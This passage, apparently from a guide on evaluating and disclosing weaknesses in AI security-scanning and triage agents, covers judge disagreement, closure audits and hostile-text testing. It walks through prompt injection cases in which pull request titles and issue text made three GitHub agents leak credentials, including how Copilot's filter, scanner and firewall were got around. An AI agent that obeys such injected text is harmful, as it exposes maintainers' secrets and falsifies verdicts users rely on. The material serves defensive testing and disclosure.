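The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 97% of responses in the Misleading category. A third model, GPT-5.2, served as the reference for the 22 categories. Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time, and the Grok judge agreed with it 89% of the time. The researchers estimated that the attack success rate for some categories could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

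Garak's evaluator matched the reference on only 2% of the Misleading responses. Random guessing would match about half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the evaluator was probably applying a different definition of success. Because its rules are fixed, it would give the same answer on every run, so repeating the test would not reveal the disagreement.

The 72% and 89% figures depend on the reference, which is also a model. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but that human was the study's first author. A different reference might change the ranking in some categories. A majority vote of three models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge, at 89.3%. Garak's own evaluators were better than the Grok judge in four categories, so replacing every evaluator with Grok gave slightly worse results than replacing only 17.

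Software vulnerabilities often leave clearer evidence than a chatbot's reply, and an operator can check a canary without a judge. The study is more relevant to verdicts that depend on interpretation, such as whether a behaviour is intended. Before using a model to grade such verdicts, an operator can run two judges on the same saved reports. If one finds 2% of closures wrong and the other finds 9%, the operator should settle what counts as an error before publishing either number. An operator who later changes the judge must also regrade the old reports, because otherwise a change in the score may reflect only the change of judge.

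### Auditing automatic closures

To find out how many valid reports an agent closes, an operator can have people check a random sample without telling them what the agent decided.

1. **Define the closures and the error.** The audit might cover every report that the agent closed by itself in October. An error might be any closed report that describes a valid vulnerability within the programme's scope that nobody had already reported. Write this down before looking at any results.
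2. **Draw the sample with code.** Choose 300 closures at random from the full list. Reports that researchers contested are not a substitute, because many people never object.
3. **Hide the agent's work.** Remove its verdict, summary and confidence, as well as the report's status and any later comments. Keep the original report and attachments.
4. **Mix in other reports.** If reviewers know that the agent closed everything in the pile, they will expect to reject everything. Add reports of the same kinds that the agent did not close, including some whose validity a test has already confirmed.
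5. **Review each report twice.** Two people decide separately, and a third settles disagreements. They need access to a test copy of the product, because some reports look wrong until someone runs the attack.
6. **Count the errors and compute the bound.** The bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 closures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a clean sample rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of reports checked. Finding some errors raises the bound:

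| Errors in 300 closures | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) | Valid reports lost in 10,000 closures, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 210 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 350 |

Even if an audit of 300 closures finds no errors, the agents could therefore still be wrongly closing 100 valid reports in every 10,000 closures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many valid reports there were. Suppose a platform receives 20,000 reports, of which 1,000 are valid, and its agents close 10,000. If 100 of the closed reports were valid, the agents have lost 10% of the valid reports.

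The reports added in step 4 show how reliable the reviewers are. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the confirmed vulnerabilities, they probably miss some in the sample too, so a bound of 1% should rise to about 1.25%.

At Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report, reviewing 300 closures twice would take 300 to 600 hours, plus time for the added reports. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 closures without an error, which is ten times as much work. A smaller operator can spread the sample over several months, as long as the agent's model and instructions stay the same. It can also check more of the closures that would do the most harm if wrong, such as those reported as high severity, and weight the results by how common each kind is.

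The bound applies to the closures as a whole. If only 30 of the 300 were closed as duplicates, the error rate among duplicate closures could still be nearly 10% even if the check found no errors in those 30. An operator who wants a 1% bound for each closure reason needs about 300 closures per reason.

### A separate test for hostile text

None of these figures measures whether someone can deceive the agent. If two of 1,000 past reports contained text written to change the verdict, and the agent obeyed it both times, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. An audit of ordinary closures could also miss the problem, because a random sample of 300 would probably include neither report.

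The operator therefore needs a second set of reports with known answers. Each report comes in a plain version and a version with hostile text added, so that the operator can trace any difference in the verdict to the addition. A third version with harmless text of similar length shows whether the extra length alone changes the result. Some hostile additions should be written to get valid findings dismissed, and others to get invalid findings confirmed. They should appear wherever outsiders can write, including code comments and the target's responses, and should include false claims as well as instructions.

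Suppose the set contains 100 valid findings. The agent confirms 90 of the plain versions and 72 of the hostile ones, including two whose plain versions it missed. The hostile text therefore caused 20 false dismissals, although the totals differ by only 18. The operator should report this rate, 20 out of 90, separately, because averaging it with results from thousands of ordinary reports would hide it.

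The statistical bound from the audit does not apply to this test, because an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works. The test should therefore give an attacking team or program a fixed number of attempts on each finding and record whether any succeed.

The operator should withhold part of this set from anyone who tunes the agent. If developers see every hostile report, they can write a filter for each one, and the next score will mostly measure how well the agent recognises old attacks.

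## Reporting a weakness in a scanner or triage bot

An operator who tests an agent with hostile text may find a weakness that only somebody else can fix. The usual way to report it is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix is released or an agreed period has passed. This works well for ordinary software, where a new version removes the faulty code. When an agent follows instructions in a stranger's text, the model, the program around it and the customer's settings may all have contributed, so it is harder to say who should fix what.

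### Comment and Control

On GitHub, an outsider can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request or report a problem by opening an issue. GitHub Actions can run a program when either arrives, and maintainers often give that program secrets, such as API keys. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (Guan, 2026) describes how text in pull requests and issues led three AI agents to reveal such secrets. Guan found the problem in Anthropic's agent, then tested the other two with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

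| Agent | Job | Where the outsider wrote | What leaked | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Looks for vulnerabilities in proposed changes | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Handles routine tasks on issues | The title and comments of an issue | A Gemini API key | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | Writes code to resolve an issue | A part of the issue that the page does not display | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 |

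Only Anthropic's agent is a security scanner. It posted the stolen secrets as a "security finding" on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. Anthropic's and Google's agents could start without any action by a maintainer. Copilot started only after somebody assigned it the issue, but that person could not see the hidden instructions.

### Finding the party that can fix it

Several parties could have prevented the leak from Claude Code Security Review. A model developer can train the model to resist injected instructions. A tool vendor can stop the agent from running commands it doesn't need, or keep secrets out of its reach. A customer can stop strangers' pull requests from starting the agent. Anthropic developed both the model and the tool, but a reporter will often have to deal with separate companies.

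Rerunning the attack with one thing changed helps to show whether the weakness lies in the buyer's settings, the tool or the model. Suppose a print shop buys a triage bot, and a false claim in a report makes the bot close a valid finding without testing it. If the attack fails under the vendor's default settings, the shop's own settings caused the problem, and the shop can fix it alone. If the attack works under the defaults, the weakness should be reported first to the tool vendor, who can make the bot test every finding before closing it. If the same text also changes the model's answer outside the tool, the model developer should be told too, but the tool vendor shouldn't wait for a better model.

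The customer's settings mattered in Guan's case too. By default, GitHub Actions does not give secrets to pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, although some projects change this. In its updated documentation, Anthropic puts more of the responsibility on customers. It recommends using the tool only on trusted pull requests and requiring a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on an outsider's pull request, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026).

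That advice is reasonable, but it removes much of the reason to have the scanner, because strangers' code most needs a security review. The maintainer also has to know what to look for before approving, and a false comment deep in the code is harder to notice than an unusual title.

### Choosing the channel

Guan reported the Anthropic and GitHub weaknesses through HackerOne and the Google weakness through Google's own reward programme. HackerOne's bounty programme covers its own AI agents, so a researcher who deceives one can report it there. If a programme's scope doesn't mention AI agents, researchers should ask before testing, because a vendor may treat an injection test on its live service as an attack.

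Another reason a private report is safer than a public issue is that the report contains text written to deceive an agent, and the vendor may use a similar agent to read its reports. The reporter can describe the attack's channel and effect in the main text, put the attack text in a separate file and warn that no AI system should process that file. The vendor's staff can then open it in a test environment.

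GitHub first closed Guan's Copilot report as "informative", a category that usually means no fix and no reward. A researcher who gets that answer from one of HackerOne's agents today can comment on the report to get a person to look at it.

### Showing the effect

A demonstration needs a repository or test account that the reporter owns, with credentials created for the test. It can start with a harmless command. Guan, for example, first made Anthropic's agent run a command that only revealed which account the agent was using. When Anthropic asked whether the same method could expose tokens or API keys, he showed that it could.

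*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used their default configurations. He presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The theft is strong evidence that the defaults were unsafe, because it did not depend on a customer's mistake. Testing this way also exposes real credentials, so a reporter should get the vendor's permission first or test a copy with the same settings.

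The Copilot report shows why the demonstration should identify the protection that failed. GitHub initially called the problem a known issue and said that it could not reproduce it. But GitHub had built three protections against the theft of credentials, and Guan had got past them all:

- A filter removed secrets from the commands the agent ran, but other programs on the same machine still held them.
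- A scanner searched outgoing code for secrets, but did not recognise them in altered form.
- A firewall limited the agent's connections, but allowed the connection to GitHub through which the secrets left.

Guan sent GitHub the part of Copilot's own code that lists the secrets to filter. GitHub then reopened the report and paid.

Someone reporting a wrong verdict can submit the same pairs of plain and hostile inputs that an operator would use to test the agent, along with proof that the finding is real. Without this evidence, the vendor may reply that the agent made an ordinary mistake.

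### Model version and success rate

A conventional exploit usually works every time on the affected version. An attack on a model may work on one run and fail on the next, so a vendor who tries it a few times can honestly fail to reproduce it. If runs are independent, the chances are:

| Success rate per run | Chance that five runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
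|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

If a report gives "6 successes in 20 runs", the vendor knows to try the attack about ten times rather than twice. The vendor can also use the success rate to test a fix. If the attack worked on 30% of runs before the fix and fails on all 20 runs afterwards, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because 20 failures in a row would occur less than 0.1% of the time without a fix. If the original success rate were 5%, they would occur 36% of the time without one.

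Guan demonstrates each attack but gives no success rate. The omission matters little for his claim that the secrets were exposed, since one success is enough to steal a key. A success rate would matter more in a report that a scanner can be misled, because any model sometimes gives a wrong verdict without an attacker's help.

The reporter should list the model and tool versions separately. A customer can pin an old version of a tool while the developer replaces the hosted model behind it, or keep an old model while the tool updates itself. The report should also include the permissions, instructions and date of the test, because a change to any of them can make the attack succeed or fail.

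### The timetable and the fixes

The published accounts don't date every step, but the main ones are clear:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Guan reports the weakness in Claude Code Security Review to Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Anthropic pays $100, raises its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and updates its documentation |
| March 2026 | GitHub pays $500 for the Copilot report |
| 15 April 2026 | Guan publishes all three attacks |

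A weakness shared by several vendors needs a single disclosure date, because publishing it for one vendor tells attackers what to try on the others. Guan waited to publish until Anthropic, GitHub and Google had all paid bounties, about five months after Anthropic's payment. This gave GitHub and Google time to respond, but during those months Anthropic's users had no public warning beyond the documentation.

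The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked a command that could reveal the secrets, but Guan points out that another command has the same effect. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said the attack should still work with different text, although he had not tried to fully bypass the fix. Google added warnings to the model's instructions but did not change the model's tools. GitHub said it was exploring ways to further restrict access to the secrets.

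Guan instead recommends listing the few tools and secrets the agent needs and denying everything else. A scanner that only reads code does not need to run arbitrary commands.

### Users who received no notice

Lyons reported that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or issued a public advisory for Guan's findings when he published them. None answered her questions for the article. Guan told her he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

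According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with lists of CVEs. These scanners can't flag a weakness that has no CVE, and the security team has no entry to track.

The argument is strongest for tools that customers install and can leave at an old version. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so GitHub can change it for everyone at once. Its users still need notice, because changing the agent doesn't recover stolen secrets. Guan advises them to check issues they previously assigned to Copilot for hidden text. If they find any, they should replace the credentials that Copilot could reach.

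Fixing a weakness without announcing it can also help attackers more than users. Anthropic changed Claude Code Security Review's code publicly, so anyone following the code could see which command the company had blocked and look for one it hadn't. Customers who didn't read the code would not have learned about the weakness.

### Two identifiers from June

In August 2026, press coverage of Meged's talk mentioned a CVE for Claude Code and a severity score of 10.0 for Gemini CLI. The official records, both from June, support a more limited conclusion than the change in practice that the coverage seemed to show.

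| | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Gemini CLI and its GitHub action |
| Record published | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Assigned by | GitHub | Google |
| Severity | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |
| What failed | A list of approved websites was too broad | The program ran commands from an untrusted settings file |
| Fixed in | Version 2.1.163 | Versions 0.39.1 (CLI) and 0.1.22 (action) |

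According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code could fetch any page from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without asking the user. An attacker who got text into Claude Code's context could make it fetch files from a repository the attacker controlled. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, so the attacker could read stolen data from the pattern of downloads.

Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, connects this CVE with an attack that ran commands and stole credentials. The CVE record lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so it doesn't cover running commands. A customer who read only the record might miss this more serious part of the research. Underhill also reports that Anthropic released several patches before the CVE.

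The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes how an attacker could run commands by including a settings file in a project. When Gemini CLI ran automatically, it trusted the project's folder and loaded the file, so the attacker's commands could run before the program's isolation took effect.

Google published an advisory on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post and two months before the CVE record. It appears in the GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) and covers a second flaw that the CVE record doesn't describe. In a mode that approves the agent's actions automatically, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on which commands it could run. Even if an operator allowed an issue-sorting bot only one harmless command, the bot could run any command, so an attacker could take over the machine through the text of an issue.

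The update fixes both flaws. But an operator who read only the CVE record and blocked the settings file instead of updating would leave the triage bot exposed to prompt injection.

Practice had therefore partly changed. Anthropic and Google now had public identifiers for attacks that could begin with untrusted text, and Google had published instructions for its users. But neither record covers Guan's reports. The Gemini documents credit other researchers, and the Claude Code record lists none. For the weakness Meged found in OpenAI's Codex, Underhill describes changes to the company's repository and documentation but mentions no CVE.

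The kind of flaw explains the difference better than severity alone. Anthropic scored Guan's finding at 9.4, while the flaw with the CVE received 6.0, although the scores may come from different versions of CVSS. Both June records describe controls that failed to do what users expected. A list of permitted tools or sites is ordinary code with a correct behaviour, so a vendor can state which version got it wrong and which corrected it.

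### Known limit or vulnerability

Vendors can reasonably argue for treating some injection reports differently. Every current model can misread hostile text as an instruction, and no update removes the problem completely. If each successful wording received its own CVE, customers would get many alerts about one limitation, often without a complete fix. It would also add work for the people who handle CVEs, and participants at a July 2026 conference already reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

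Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub called the exposed secrets a known architectural limitation.

Vendors make a related argument that a user who trusts a folder has accepted the risk of what it contains. Some coding agents ask the user whether to trust a project, then load its settings without asking again. Antunovic writes in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed a February 2026 report about this without a fix. In 2025 GitHub responded similarly to a finding from Tenable, a security company, saying that its workspace-trust setting covered the case.

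A vendor can cite a trust setting as a defense only if somebody chose to trust the files. Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically when no person was present, and Google changed that in April. Usually, nobody has chosen to trust the files a triage bot receives either, because they come from strangers. A trust setting can't excuse the vendor of a product meant to examine untrusted material.

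Documentation has a similar weakness as a defence. Anthropic updated its security guidance after Guan's report. New customers can learn from its warning what the product can't withstand, but those who had already installed the scanner had no particular reason to reread the page. Even if the vendor is right that the model's behaviour is a known limit, it may still owe these customers a notice, because that limit, combined with a shell and an API key, exposes them to theft.

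The standards are still unsettled. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, mention a draft guide on when AI weaknesses, including prompt injection, should receive identifiers. The group drafting it emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, has an entry for prompt injection, with a warning that attacks through third-party material may belong under a different one. Two people who agree on what happened could therefore classify it differently.

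### A changed verdict with no stolen secret

In all the cases above that received a CVE, an attacker could steal data or run commands. A scanner can also fail its users without leaking data or running an attacker's commands. Suppose a comment in a malicious package makes a scanner declare the package clean, and the print shop installs it. The attacker has then chosen the scanner's verdict, which is the only thing the scanner produces.

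The CVE Program's general definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker who controls a scanner's verdict has arguably harmed integrity, since the team using the scanner relies on information that the attacker altered. A vendor could answer that the scanner only gives a fallible opinion and that the malicious package causes the harm.

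The disagreement has a large effect on the severity score. Take an attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by a user, stays within the scanner's own authority and affects nothing except the verdict. Under CVSS 3.1, the version with eight ratings, its score depends on one of them:

| Effect on integrity | Score |
|---|---|
| None, because the verdict is only advice | 0.0 |
| Low, because the attacker alters some verdicts | 5.3 |
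| High, because users rely on the verdict to admit or block code | 7.5 |

The case for an identifier is stronger when the verdict acts as a control. If the shop's system installs every package that passes the scan, changing "malicious" to "clean" gets the package installed. If an engineer reads the verdict and then decides, the attack has a less direct effect, although the engineer may still believe the false verdict. The case is also stronger when the vendor can fix the tool in a particular version, for example by making it report an unreadable answer as "not scanned" instead of "clean".

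The closest example among the cases here is the 2024 attack on HackerOne's assistant. The researchers earned a reward for changing a severity rating, without stealing any secret. But HackerOne runs the assistant itself, so customers had no old version to replace, and the reward doesn't show whether an installed scanner with the same weakness would get a CVE.

The vendor often makes the first decision about whether a reported weakness receives a CVE identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers, and many vendors are CNAs for their own products. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. It has also hired a head of vulnerability disclosure. The designation could speed up Anthropic's notices, but it also gives the company more influence over which of its weaknesses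 receive identifiers.

If a vendor refuses a researcher's request for an identifier, the researcher can appeal, and somebody else may then issue it, as Stenberg observed about curl. Participants can also propose clearer rules, and the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* require the secretariat to present these proposals to the board. A separate CVE Program document, *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, supplements those rules for vulnerabilities that AI companies discover.

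A vendor that is unsure whether a changed verdict qualifies can publish an advisory first and settle the question later. Google's advisory was public for two months before its CVE record.

### What an advisory should contain

Google's advisory is a useful model because it tells operators what to change and which workflows the update may break. An advisory about a changed verdict would need more:

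| Reader's question | Google's advisory | For a changed verdict, add |
|---|---|---|
| Am I affected? | The affected versions, when they run without a person present | The model versions and settings tested |
| What can an attacker do? | Run commands through an untrusted folder or issue | Which verdict changes, in which direction, and on how many runs |
| What should I do? | Update, then decide whether the workflow's inputs are trusted | Which permission to remove if updating is impossible |
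| What will the update break? | Some workflows will lose settings or fail silently | Any change in false confirmations and false dismissals |
| Did someone attack me? | Not covered | The dates of exposure and which old verdicts to check |

The last row matters because an update doesn't reopen findings the agent has already dismissed. Suppose the print shop's bot closed 400 findings while it was vulnerable. Rechecking them all at 30 minutes each would take 200 hours. If the shop learns from the advisory that the attack works only through code comments, and the bot relied on a comment in 40 of those closures, the shop can recheck those 40 first, in 20 hours.

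A CVE identifier helps the advisory reach people who don't know they use the product. Red Hat lists its OpenShift Dev Spaces as containing Claude Code 2.1.138, an affected version. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* gives the status as "Fix deferred" and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards. A Dev Spaces customer might never read Anthropic's announcements, but can find the problem by searching for the CVE.

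The same example shows why a vendor should hold back some details after releasing a fix. The vendor can state in the advisory that text in a pull request's title reaches an agent with access to secrets, because operators need this to judge the risk and remove the agent's permission to read secrets. Until most users have updated, the vendor can leave out the attack text, how the attacker disguised the stolen data and any script that automates the theft. If the fix blocks only one command, these details also help attackers against updated systems, so the vendor should withhold them until a fix removes the unnecessary access.

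Withholding the attack text makes it harder for customers to check that the update worked, but the vendor can give them a test that doesn't need it. The test plants a canary where the agent's secrets would normally be, then runs an ordinary program with the agent's permissions to see whether it can read the canary. If it can, the installation is still exposed, whatever wording an attacker might use. There is no such simple test for attacks that change the agent's verdict, so the vendor can offer to run a private set of hostile reports against the customer's configuration and report how many verdicts changed.
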